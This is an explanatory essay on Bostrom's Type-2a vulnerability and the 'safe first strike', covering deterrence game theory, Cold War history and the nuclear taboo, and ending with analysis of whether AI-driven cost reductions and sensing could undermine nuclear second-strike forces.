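# Bostrom's Type-2a vulnerability: when technology gives powerful states a reason to strike first

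## What a Type-2a vulnerability is

A Type-2a vulnerability is a level of technology at which a few powerful actors, usually states, can wreck civilization and have reasons to do so. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, introduced the term for one of four ways in which technological progress could end in catastrophe. His main example is a "safe first strike". A country that can destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in one blow, and so expects little retaliation, has far less to lose by attacking than a country whose rival can hit back. The example comes from nuclear deterrence theory, but Bostrom means the class to include other technologies too, and he lists artificial intelligence among those that might one day belong to it.

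### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, either invariably or by default. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than careful policy. No one can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

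The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's more careful version is conditional. If technological development continues, civilization will at some point acquire capabilities that make its own devastation "extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition is more or less the present state of the world, and it has three features:

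1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
2. Limited global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving coordination problems between states, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
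3. Diverse motives. Many people and governments pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP lasting over a decade. For scale, he notes that 15 per cent is more than double the share of humanity killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu together, and that world GDP fell by perhaps 15 per cent in the Great Depression. He deliberately sets the threshold well below extinction because he is asking when the danger would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in policing and world order, and a nuclear holocaust that left survivors would surely qualify.

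Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that no ordinary test could settle the hypothesis, because it concerns all possible future technologies, though knowledge of fires, pandemics and nuclear weapons can make it more or less plausible.

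### Four types, and the motives behind them

Bostrom sorts civilizational vulnerabilities into four types. A Type-2a vulnerability exists at a level of technology where powerful actors "have the ability to produce civilization-devastating harms" and, while the semi-anarchic default condition lasts, "face incentives to use that ability". In Type-1 ("easy nukes"), mass destruction becomes so easy that members of the apocalyptic residual carry it out. In Type-2b ("worse global warming"), a great many actors each have a reason to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation. In Type-0 ("surprising strangelets", after a hypothetical physics experiment that converts the planet into exotic matter), a technology with a hidden risk devastates civilization by accident.

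The definition requires both ability and incentive, and the incentive separates Type-2a from Type-1. Suppose that one actor in a million would choose mass destruction. Among eight billion people, that is about 8,000 people, and if each could build a bomb in a kitchen, civilization would be in deep trouble. Among the nine states that have nuclear weapons, it is practically none. A handful of actors with the power to devastate the world therefore becomes alarming only when ordinary motives push them towards using it. Bostrom's example of such a motive is pre-emption, in which a perfectly sane government could attack because it believes that the enemy is about to strike.

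The types are harder to separate than the arithmetic suggests, because a state is made up of many people. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg, the former nuclear war planner, for the claim that American authority to launch was at times delegated several levels down the chain of command. The more people who can launch the weapons, the more a rare motive matters, even among "powerful actors". Still, the typical Type-2a case is a government doing what many other governments would do in its position.

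### The safe first strike, change by change

Bostrom's main example is an altered version of the Cold War. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, meaning each could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Nuclear strategists widely credit this capability with making the standoff more stable. A successful counterforce strike, which targets the enemy's weapons and military forces rather than its cities, would have destroyed it. Bostrom imagines that technology had developed differently, so that such a strike would work.

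Missile submarines did the most to guarantee retaliation, because planners believed that no attacker could find and sink a fleet of them in a first strike. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track, which would let an attacker target them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists such a "transparent ocean" among the superweapons that AI might make possible.

On land, the defender relies on hardened silos and road-mobile missile launchers. Bostrom supposes that nuclear weapons are more fragile than they really are, so that an explosion destroys other nuclear weapons at a substantially greater distance. A near miss would then be enough to disable a silo, and one warhead might disable several neighboring silos. An attacker would also need far fewer warheads to destroy mobile launchers, because the area a blast covers grows with the square of its radius. If the lethal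 radius doubles, about a quarter as many warheads can cover the region where the launchers are hiding.

A defender whose weapons cannot survive an attack can use them only by firing before the attack lands. Strategists call this launch on warning, and it depends on seeing the incoming missiles in time. In his scenario, Bostrom therefore assumes that launches are very hard to detect, so the victim learns of the strike when the warheads explode.

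For a time, the United States kept bombers in the air at all times, where they would survive an undetected missile attack on their bases. Bostrom mentions this practice only as a costly one that raised the risk of accidents and unauthorized attacks, and none of his changes clearly defeats it. That may be why he concludes only that it "might have been impossible" to ensure a second-strike capability.

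With these changes in place, whichever side struck first would come through relatively unscathed and the other would be destroyed. The strike would be safe only in the sense that the attacker would end up far better off than the victim. Bostrom concedes in a note that fallout would reach the attacker's allies and, to some degree, its own territory, and that a worldwide depression would follow. He also allows that the safety might exist only in the attacker's mind, because war planners of the period largely ignored nuclear winter, the cooling of the climate by soot from burning cities. A mistaken belief that a strike was safe would give leaders the same incentive to attack as a correct one.

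His last change adds to what a state could gain by striking first. In the real world, he writes, the main attraction of striking first is that it removes the fear of being struck. But suppose a large nuclear attack also brought great economic gains, say because automated manufacturing had made raw materials much more valuable, or because population growth had done the same for farmland. There could be political gains too, if a state that had shown it would use nuclear weapons could then coerce others. Some scholars of international relations believe that conquest no longer pays in modern economies and that this is an important reason for peace. If that trend reversed, a state would have a reason to attack even a rival it fully trusted.

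None of these technologies is a black ball on its own. Submarine tracking does little for an attacker who cannot also destroy the silos. Bostrom's wording fits this, since he defines Type-1 and Type-0 vulnerabilities in terms of "some technology" but Type-2a in terms of "some level of technology". Nielsen argues more generally that an invention's destructive power depends on everything around it, much as fire is less dangerous in a city with firefighters and fire-resistant materials. Identifying a Type-2a vulnerability therefore requires looking at whole arsenals and the defenses they face.

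### How far the class stretches

The harm need not be deliberate. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the Trinity test of 1945 proved them right. In 1954 physicists calculated that another test, Castle Bravo, would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. Bostrom imagines a history, which he calls "Castle Bravissimo", in which a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and the scientists overlooked that instead of the lithium reaction.

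At first this looks like a pure accident, and so like Type-0. But Bostrom then imagines that the calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance of ending all life, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they would have feared that Hitler would not, and they might well have judged the test worth the risk. (According to Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, Werner Heisenberg did discuss a possible runaway reaction with Hitler, and this may have reduced Hitler's interest in the bomb.) Bostrom counts this version as Type-2a because rivalry gives the actors a reason to gamble, though none of them wants a catastrophe, and the gamble creates a risk externality, a risk that one actor's choice imposes on everyone else. His test for Type-0 is whether the key actors would have gone ahead even if they had been able to coordinate.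 He adds in a note that a race to build superintelligent machines could take the same form as the Type-2a version.

In another note, Bostrom considers whether several regimes might jointly reach the devastation threshold by killing their own people. Mass murder on that scale usually hurts a ruler today, since it provokes revolt and ruins the economy. Bostrom imagines a centralized AI police force that could suppress any resistance, and robots that could replace the workers. He thinks the danger may be smaller than it sounds because these technologies would also weaken the motive to kill. A ruler with such a police force could keep power without killing anyone, and an automated economy could support everyone on a small share of its income. Whether this case counts as Type-2a therefore depends on whether rulers would still have an incentive to use their ability to kill.

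Bostrom also names artificial intelligence in the main text, along with biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing and swarms of killer drones, as a possible source of another "safe first strike". His earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group discussion of the book, one reader recalls Bostrom's point that risk aversion might hold such a power back: the United States would probably have declined even odds of world hegemony or destruction. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how such a lead might arise, defines the concept to include willingness as well as ability, on the ground that an option nobody would ever use is hardly an advantage.

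Having a decisive strategic advantage is better treated here as separate from causing devastation that meets Bostrom's threshold. A state could hold such an advantage and never use it. It could also use it to dominate everyone else without much killing, which might be a disaster for freedom but still fall short of the threshold.

### What Bostrom would do about it

States in a safe-first-strike world have a collective action problem. Each has a strong reason to strike, but all would be better off if none did. Greater caution by one state does not help much, because its rival can still attack. Bostrom's answer is effective global governance, meaning an institution that can reliably make states cooperate even when cooperation conflicts with their vital security interests. It could order every nuclear weapon dismantled and inspect as intrusively as necessary, perhaps keeping its own arsenal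 in case some state tried to rebuild in secret. With such an institution, he writes, the solution "becomes trivial". He doubts that the world could wait for the danger to appear before building one, because treaties can take decades to negotiate and the time between a clear warning and when protection must be in place could be very short.

More peaceful attitudes would also help. Because there are few actors, a change of attitude in a few governments could matter a great deal. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less frightening between countries that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. Bostrom thinks such a change would be hard to bring about, though easier than reforming almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual. It would presumably work best where the motive to attack is fear. If attacking brought economic gains, trust between rivals would remove only part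 of the motive.

Domestic surveillance, Bostrom's chief remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities, can help a government stop a lone terrorist, but in Type-2a the danger comes from governments themselves. He observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it equally plausible that, without reliable ways of settling international disputes, it would on balance create or worsen Type-2a vulnerabilities.

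The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2018 post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that Bostrom says little about the costs of stronger governance. Bostrom justifies this by saying the costs are well known. Hanson answers that anyone looking for new advantages of governance in strange futures should look just as hard for new disadvantages, and that unlikely, extreme scenarios can be found on both sides. Bostrom partly addresses this in his article. He warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology could end political progress for good, and he presents his whole argument as one consideration in favor of stronger governance, without judging whether the benefits outweigh the costs. This reply is fair, but it mostly covers familiar costs, and Hanson was asking for a search for new ones. Hanson also complains that nobody has produced data showing small groups becoming more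 destructive over time. That complaint applies to Type-1 vulnerabilities but not to Type-2a, because nobody doubts how destructive the nuclear powers can be.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* raises a sharper objection, to the word "trivial". A government with the power to solve a problem may not solve it. States could stop subsidizing fossil fuels, for instance, but many have not. Nor would a single world state end war, since some of the deadliest conflicts, including the American Civil War, took place inside states. Bostrom can answer part of this, because he means *effective* governance, and an institution that fails to restrain its members is not effective in his sense. But that makes "trivial" true almost by definition and moves all the difficulty into building the institution. The essay's other point is harder to dismiss. Governments committed some of history's worst massacres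 against their own people, and a world state that turned on its subjects would be Bostrom's own case of the murderous regime, with no other state left to intervene.

### From "face incentives" to "extremely likely"

The definition of Type-2a requires only that powerful actors "face incentives" to cause devastation, although the hypothesis is about technology that makes devastation extremely likely. The definitions of the other three types all include the outcome: devastation is extremely likely in Type-1, the combined effect of many actions in Type-2b, and the default result in Type-0. An incentive can be weak, or other considerations can outweigh it. During the American nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s, for example, senior officers urged a preventive war (an attack on an enemy expected to become too strong later), but no president ordered one.

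Bostrom's definition must require more than it literally says, because the literal reading already fits the present. He says that the Cold War arsenals were more than enough to devastate civilization, and he grants that a first strike has some attraction in the real world because it would relieve the fear of being hit. States therefore have both the ability and an incentive, yet he also says that humanity has not drawn a black ball. The text around the definition suggests that he meant a strong incentive, since he writes there of technology that "strongly incentivizes" destruction and of states that face "strong incentives".

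Even "strong" does not close the gap. For devastation to be extremely likely, the reasons for attacking must outweigh everything that holds leaders back, including conscience, domestic politics and doubt about whether the plan will work. The situation must also last, since a vulnerability can close again when, say, someone invents a quieter submarine. And the attack must actually do enough harm. As a rough model, let *p* be the chance in any year that some state strikes, *T* the number of years the vulnerability stays open, and *d* the chance that a strike crosses the devastation threshold. If *p* stays constant and one strike settles the matter, the probability of devastation is

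[1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*] × *d*

If the chance of attack is 2 per cent each year, the chance that somebody strikes within fifty years is about 64 per cent. If half of such strikes would cross the threshold, the chance of devastation is 32 per cent. That is horrifying, but it does not make devastation "extremely likely". For the chance to reach 95 per cent over fifty years, the yearly chance of attack would have to be about 6 per cent, even if every strike were devastating. A single 1 per cent gamble, as in Castle Bravissimo, falls much further short. Rivalry could lead states to repeat such gambles, but it would take about 230 of them to bring the total risk to 90 per cent.

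The quantity *d* causes a problem for the main example. Near its end the Soviet Union had fewer than 300 million people, under 6 per cent of the world's population. An attacker could have killed all of them without reaching 15 per cent, and a counterforce strike is aimed at weapons rather than people. Reaching Bostrom's threshold would take famine from nuclear winter, a worldwide economic collapse, or retaliation by weapons that the attacker missed. Nuclear winter and retaliation would also harm the attacker. So a supposedly safe first strike is most likely to devastate civilization when the attacker has underestimated the danger to itself.

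## Why a safe first strike creates pressure to attack

A safe first strike creates more or less pressure to attack depending on the government's motive. The government may fear an imminent attack (pre-emption), fear a rival's future strength (prevention) or simply want to gain from war.

Officials often confuse pre-emption with prevention, according to the foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray, though only preventive war is controversial. The two differ in how much evidence a government has, according to an article from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute. A government that sees its enemy preparing for war has more evidence than one that is guessing about the distant future. But preparations may be defensive, and governments are rarely sure enough to act on them. The article cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who counted only three pre-emptive wars in a century: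 the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six Day War of 1967. The Six Day War comes closest to Bostrom's example. Egypt's aircraft were exposed on their airfields, and Israel destroyed most of them within hours.

### The burglar and the ten bombers

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) illustrates pre-emption with a burglary. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But if shooting first gives an advantage, each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same. Schelling calls this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

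If both men were sure to live long enough to shoot back accurately, shooting first would give no advantage. Schelling therefore distinguishes a balance of terror in which either side can destroy the other from one in which both can do so no matter who strikes first, and only the second is stable.

Many people in the 1950s assumed that deterrence between the superpowers was already stable. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1959), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued that it might not be. He cited a journalist's claim that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter even an enemy with ten thousand missiles. This is plausible only if the ten bombs are certain to arrive. Wohlstetter calculated that, even with the bombers dispersed in very strong shelters, the chance of one surviving the attack aimed at it would be about one in a million.

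Surviving the attack is also only one of six hurdles on his list. A retaliatory force must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through air defenses and destroy its target despite shelters and evacuation. If a bomber had an independent 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles, it would clear all five only about one time in three. An attacker can study all six and strike when the defender is weakest.

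Counting weapons is therefore a poor way to measure deterrence. Schelling remarks that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of surviving. He also concludes that measures against surprise attack should protect weapons before people. A missile gives its owner a reason to shoot first if it can destroy the enemy's missiles, but not if it can only hit cities.

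### Fear as a two-state game

A small game illustrates the pressure. Two states each choose whether to wait or strike, and the table gives one state's loss for each combination of choices.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | *b* |
| **Strike** | *a* | *c* |

Let *p* be the chance, in this state's opinion, that its rival will strike. Waiting then costs *pb* on average, and striking costs (1 − *p*)*a* + *pc*. Striking is the cheaper choice when

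*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b* − *c*)

Schelling gives an equivalent rule in a footnote. He compares the odds of an enemy attack with the loss from attacking by mistake (*a*) divided by the loss from holding back by mistake (*b* − *c*).

The pressure to strike first depends heavily on how vulnerable each side's weapons are. As an illustration, suppose that, relative to peace, striking alone means a loss of 10, being struck while waiting a loss of 100, and striking at the same time a loss of 60. The threshold probability of an enemy attack, above which striking is the better choice, is then 10/50, or 0.2. A government that sees one chance in four of an attack should therefore strike, even though it prefers peace to any war. If both sides instead have secure retaliatory forces, suppose that striking alone means a loss of 95 and the other two outcomes a loss of 100 each. The threshold rises to 1, so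 even a government certain that it was about to be attacked would gain nothing by striking first.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, calls this threshold the "critical risk". He assumes that a state that decides to strike always strikes first, which makes *c* equal to *a* and reduces the formula to *a*/*b*, or only 0.1 for the vulnerable forces above. Ellsberg used the idea to criticize a plan to base unprotected American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily destroy the missiles in a first strike, so they would do little to make that strike worse for the Soviet Union. But they would make an American first strike much worse for it. Soviet *b* would rise while Soviet *a* stayed about the same, so Moscow would need less suspicion than before to prefer striking. Submarines and hardened or mobile missiles raise the threshold by raising *a*.

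The same game can describe a preventive attack if peace also brings a loss. Suppose a state expects to decline, so it loses *w* instead of 0 when both sides wait. The threshold becomes (*a* − *w*) / (*a* − *w* + *b* − *c*). In the vulnerable case, a *w* of 5 lowers it from 0.2 to about 0.11. If *w* exceeds *a*, the state would rather strike even if it were sure its rival would wait. Ellsberg mentions defeat in a limited war, failing alliances and uprisings at home as events that could make peace look worse.

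### Does fear feed on itself?

Schelling concluded that mutual fear of attack would mostly not lead two rational players into war. He was examining a spiral in which one side thinks the other may attack because it fears being attacked, and so decides to attack first.

In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5. He adds a known chance that each side will attack irrationally or by accident. If that chance is 20 per cent on both sides, each still does better by waiting and can see that the other does too, so neither has to worry that the other will attack out of fear. The same is true whenever the chance is below 50 per cent on both sides. If it rises above 50 per cent for even one side, both attack at once.

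The result depends on both sides knowing the danger and calculating correctly. Schelling found a spiral when he let the burglar and the householder shoot from nerves, because each man's fear makes him more likely to fire, which frightens the other. He found another in warning systems, where the players can be perfectly rational. A radar operator can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. A government that grows more afraid of attack will accept weaker evidence before it "retaliates", which makes a false alarm more likely to start a war. Its rival then has more to fear and may lower its own standard of evidence. Depending on the numbers, this process either levels off or keeps escalating.

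Both sides would be safer if they agreed to require more evidence of an attack before striking, but neither can check whether the other would do so in a future crisis. Schelling suggests changing the equipment instead. For example, a rich state might pay to improve its enemy's warning system.

That remedy would not be available in Bostrom's altered Cold War, where nobody can detect a launch. Radar would cause fewer false alarms, but leaders would have to rely on spies' reports, speeches and guesswork to judge the danger, while their weapons were vulnerable and their threshold for striking was low.

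### When the prize is worth a war

So far the attacker has wanted only to avoid something worse. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper mainly about AI, includes a nuclear comparison that covers attack for gain. Let *V* be the value of the prize, π the chance that the strike disarms the rival, *D* the cost of retaliation if it does not, and *I* the cost of attacking in any case. The attack is worth π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* on average. If waiting is safe and worth 0, attacking pays when

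*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Suppose, again only for illustration, that *I* = 1 and *D* = 100. If the strike has an even chance of working (π = 0.5), the prize must be worth more than 102, which exceeds the damage from retaliation. At π = 0.9 the prize need only be worth about 12, and at π = 0.99 about 2. As the strike becomes more likely to work, much smaller prizes become sufficient reason for war.

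Small errors in estimating π therefore matter a great deal. A government that believed its chance of success was 99 per cent when it was really 90 per cent would attack for a prize one-sixth the size needed to justify the risk. No government can test its estimate by rehearsing a disarming strike on a real enemy.

Tan's comparison leaves out fear because it treats waiting as safe. If the rival may also strike, fear adds to the motive that the prize provides. Suppose that π is 0.9, that being struck means a loss of 100, and that the state's own attack would come before the rival's. With a 5 per cent chance of an enemy attack, the prize needed to justify striking falls from about 12 to under 7. At 11 per cent it falls to zero, so fear alone gives the state enough reason to attack.

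The gains from a first strike might not be large. One gain Bostrom imagines is the power to coerce other states after a successful strike. Avey (2023), in *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review of recent books on nuclear competition, cites work by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that nuclear weapons help states to deter attacks but not to force concessions. They found the same for nuclear superiority. This is evidence against large political gains, though Bostrom is describing a state that has just destroyed a nuclear rival, which would presumably frighten other states more than one that only has nuclear weapons.

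### Assurance or enforcement

First strikes motivated by fear need different remedies from those motivated by gain. When fear is the only motive, a state is worse off striking alone than keeping the peace, so if it trusts its rival to wait, it does best by waiting too. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by abandoning it alone. When weapons are vulnerable, mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because a state that expects to be attacked would rather attack too. The outcome depends on what the states expect of each other.

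Assuring an enemy that no attack is coming can therefore be enough to keep it from striking first. Schelling points to President Eisenhower's "open skies" proposal of 1955, under which each superpower would have let the other photograph its territory from the air. A state that is not planning an attack benefits from letting its enemy see that. Schelling also thought a state might prefer not to have some military capabilities, because they frighten the other side into shooting first.

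The vulnerable case changes if striking alone brings a net gain of 5 instead of a loss of 10. Striking is then better than peace if the rival waits, and if the rival strikes, a state that strikes back at once loses 60 instead of 100. Each state therefore attacks whatever it expects the other to do, and both lose 60 when they could have lost nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Open skies would not help here, and a state that wanted to attack for gain would be pleased to learn that its rival was unprepared. Restraint now requires enforcement through a penalty or authority that makes striking worse than waiting. Bostrom's argument for global governance is much stronger in this case than when states attack out of fear.

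Schelling describes one other way out, making the attack less likely to succeed. Suppose winning a war is worth 1.5 to a state and peace is worth 1. If a surprise attack succeeds only 60 per cent of the time and a failed one is worth nothing, attempting it is worth 0.9, and peace is again the better choice. But in a Type-2a world, defenders cannot make their forces survivable enough to lower the odds of success this far. States could agree to give up the weapons that make the attack work, but each would have a reason to cheat, so they would again need enforcement.

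### The Cold War record

The American nuclear monopoly lasted until the Soviet test of August 1949. No enemy could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and everyone expected the monopoly to end, so the case for preventive war was about as strong as it would ever be. President Truman still did not attack. NSC-68, a strategy review his advisers wrote in 1950, rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. It also argued that atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, or stop it from dominating most of Eurasia.

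Truman's decision not to attack the Soviet Union counts against any claim that a state with a temporary nuclear advantage will inevitably use it. But it is a weaker test of the theory than it seems, because a first strike would not have been safe. The American stockpile was small, and the Soviet army could have retaliated in Europe with conventional forces. Moral reluctance and military doubt both discouraged an attack, so it is hard to tell how much each held Truman back.

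American war plans fit the theory better. According to Bostrom, planners were much more inclined to strike the Soviet arsenal pre-emptively in a crisis before the mid-1960s, when both sides came to have reasonably secure forces. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, gives one reason for the change in policy in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*. He spent most of a year studying ways to limit the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack, and concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any of them more cheaply by enlarging its attack. Washington then gave priority to a secure second strike. But leaders don't necessarily act on war plans. The Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 both came before the mid-1960s, and neither ended in a first strike.

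Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a period of the Cold War when the Navy could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew where they were, in port or at sea. The commander felt able to do "something quite serious" to the missile submarines at very short notice. If the commander was right, one part of Bostrom's altered Cold War happened, and the United States did not attack.

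That is reassuring only up to a point. It is one officer's recollection, and the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, so even a perfect attack at sea would have left the United States open to retaliation. But the submarine story, if true, supports critics of the "nuclear revolution" theory in a dispute that Avey describes. The theory holds that once both sides can retaliate, neither can win a nuclear war, and that this stalemate is almost impossible to undo. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two of the critics under review, argue that states struggle to reach such a stalemate and to keep it.

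### Luck or robust deterrence

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Avey notes that even conventional war between nuclear powers has been exceedingly rare. Some people who looked closely at the Cold War thought this was largely luck. Bostrom cites Carl Lundgren's estimate, based on a set of near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also reports President Kennedy's view that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. But he notes that Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, prominent scholars of international security, think the probability was very low throughout the Cold War.

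The peace is only weak evidence of how high the risk of war was. An even chance of war over the 42 years from the first Soviet nuclear test to the end of the Soviet Union is equivalent to a risk of about 1.6 per cent a year. Someone who began by thinking that figure and a risk close to zero were equally likely should, after 42 peaceful years, favor the lower risk by only about two to one. We could learn more from near misses if we knew how often such events lead to war, but nobody knows.

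Theory supports the robust view, because a state that cannot win a war has no reason to start one. Avey points out that even critics of the nuclear revolution concede that war between nuclear powers is unlikely. He thinks parts of their own argument explain why, since leaders fear that any fighting could escalate out of control.

War can still start when both sides have secure forces. A state's threat to launch an attack that would lead to its own destruction is hard to believe, so Schelling argued that states bargain by raising the risk that war will start by accident. The side more willing to run that risk can then prevail. Avey observes that war becomes more likely if both sides try this at once. On this account, a crisis like the one over Cuba could have been very dangerous even though neither government would have gained from striking first.

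I lean towards thinking the two readings are less opposed than they sound.

Secure forces can make a deliberate attack pointless, but accidents and misjudgments remain a danger. A safe first strike would mainly bring back the risk of deliberate attack.

### The nuclear taboo

Nuclear powers have also fought enemies that had no nuclear weapons without using their own, as the United States did in Korea and Vietnam. Deterrence cannot easily explain this restraint. Many scholars, most prominently the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, credit a nuclear taboo, a widely shared moral revulsion against any use of these weapons. Rival explanations for each case include fear of the Soviet response, a shortage of good targets and reluctance to set a precedent.

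In the two-state game, a taboo lowers the payoff from striking by *t*, whether or not the rival also strikes. The threshold becomes (*a* + *t*) / (*a* + *b* − *c*). For the vulnerable forces described earlier, a *t* of 20 raises it from 0.2 to 0.6, so a government would strike only if it thought an enemy attack more likely than not. In Tan's comparison, the same taboo raises the prize needed by *t*/π. A strong enough taboo could turn a case of gain back into a case of fear, where assurance can work.

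This restraint would matter most in a safe-first-strike world, because it does not depend on the victim's ability to hit back. But it might also be weakest there, because leaders who believe an attack is coming can tell themselves they are acting in self-defense. The taboo is also specific to nuclear weapons, so a state that could disarm its rival by other means might not feel bound by it.

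## Whether AI could make a first strike safe

States protect their nuclear weapons from a first strike by hardening them in silos and bunkers, hiding them at sea or on the road, and building enough that some should survive. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, whom Bostrom cites, argued in 2017 that better computers were already making hardened and hidden weapons easier to destroy.

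The Belfer Center's research summary *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. If each warhead hits or misses independently, an attacker who wanted to be 99 per cent sure of destroying one silo would have needed about 49 of the older warheads, but only two of the newer ones. For 200 silos, the requirement falls from about 9,800 warheads to 400.

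Hiding has also become harder. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and faster ways to process the data they collect. Still, Lieber and Press expect the most powerful states to keep forces that can survive a first strike, while weaker states with small arsenals struggle to do so.

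In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for doubting that American missile submarines would survive. This gap is serious because even an accurate warhead can't destroy a submarine if the attacker doesn't know where it is.

### Six requirements for a disarming strike

Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could make even submarines vulnerable by the mid-2030s. Pimpale, an AI policy researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists six things that an attacker would have to achieve together:

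1. Stop the enemy from launching on warning.
2. Find every missile submarine and destroy them all within minutes.
3. Find and destroy the mobile launchers on land.
4. Destroy the silos, which takes almost a direct hit.
5. Shoot down any missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the nuclear taboo.

He thinks all of this is physically possible but has so far cost too much to do at the necessary scale. AI could lower that cost by doing most of the design, engineering and paperwork. His forecast does not depend on superintelligence or better robots.

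A first strike would be easier if it came as a surprise. In an earlier essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale points out that in peacetime Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and their bombers on known airfields, so only a handful of submarines at sea are hard to locate. Missiles fired from the attacker's submarines near the coast could arrive in about ten minutes, and he thinks the target's leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a launch.

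Pimpale proposes finding the submarines with two kinds of satellite. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, by day or night and through cloud. Satellites with lidar, which measures distance using pulses of light, could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 meters, but only in clear weather. Neither works under sea ice, and a submarine that stays deep and moves slowly leaves less of a wake. Since the satellites would detect each submarine only intermittently, underwater drones would have to follow it until the attack. He concedes that no single sensor would be decisive.

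Missile defense would intercept any missiles that survived the strike. The United States has only 44 interceptors for this purpose, by his count, and each has about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. He imagines roughly 100,000 more in orbit, a revival of the 1980s "Brilliant Pebbles" concept, which cost too much at the time.

### The price of an interceptor

Pimpale's economic argument is about the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to neutralize each extra weapon the other side buys. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, every dollar spent on missiles forces the other side to spend ten. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, every dollar spent on missiles forces the other side to spend only ten cents, and a state can no longer preserve its deterrent by building more missiles.

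These prices are only illustrations, but they are based on a hundredfold fall. Pimpale's article forecasts about a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware, which would merely bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's.

Even a tenfold cost reduction is hard to justify from Pimpale's main evidence, the accounts of two rocket companies. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI made all of this free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of what they were. The rest of the reduction would have to come from production, which includes welding and materials as well as engineering. Pimpale gives a good example of how far production costs might fall. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand.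 But much of the difference comes from spreading the cost of research and testing over very few units, so mass production would reduce it even without AI.

Another difficulty is that interceptors in low orbit keep moving, so most will be over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile launches. If one in twenty were within reach, stopping one more missile from the same area would take twenty more interceptors. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost $2 million, so the $1 million missile would again be cheaper.

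Pimpale also assumes that the defender's costs stay the same. A defender whose AI is a few years behind the best would still save money, but later.

### Why deterrence might hold

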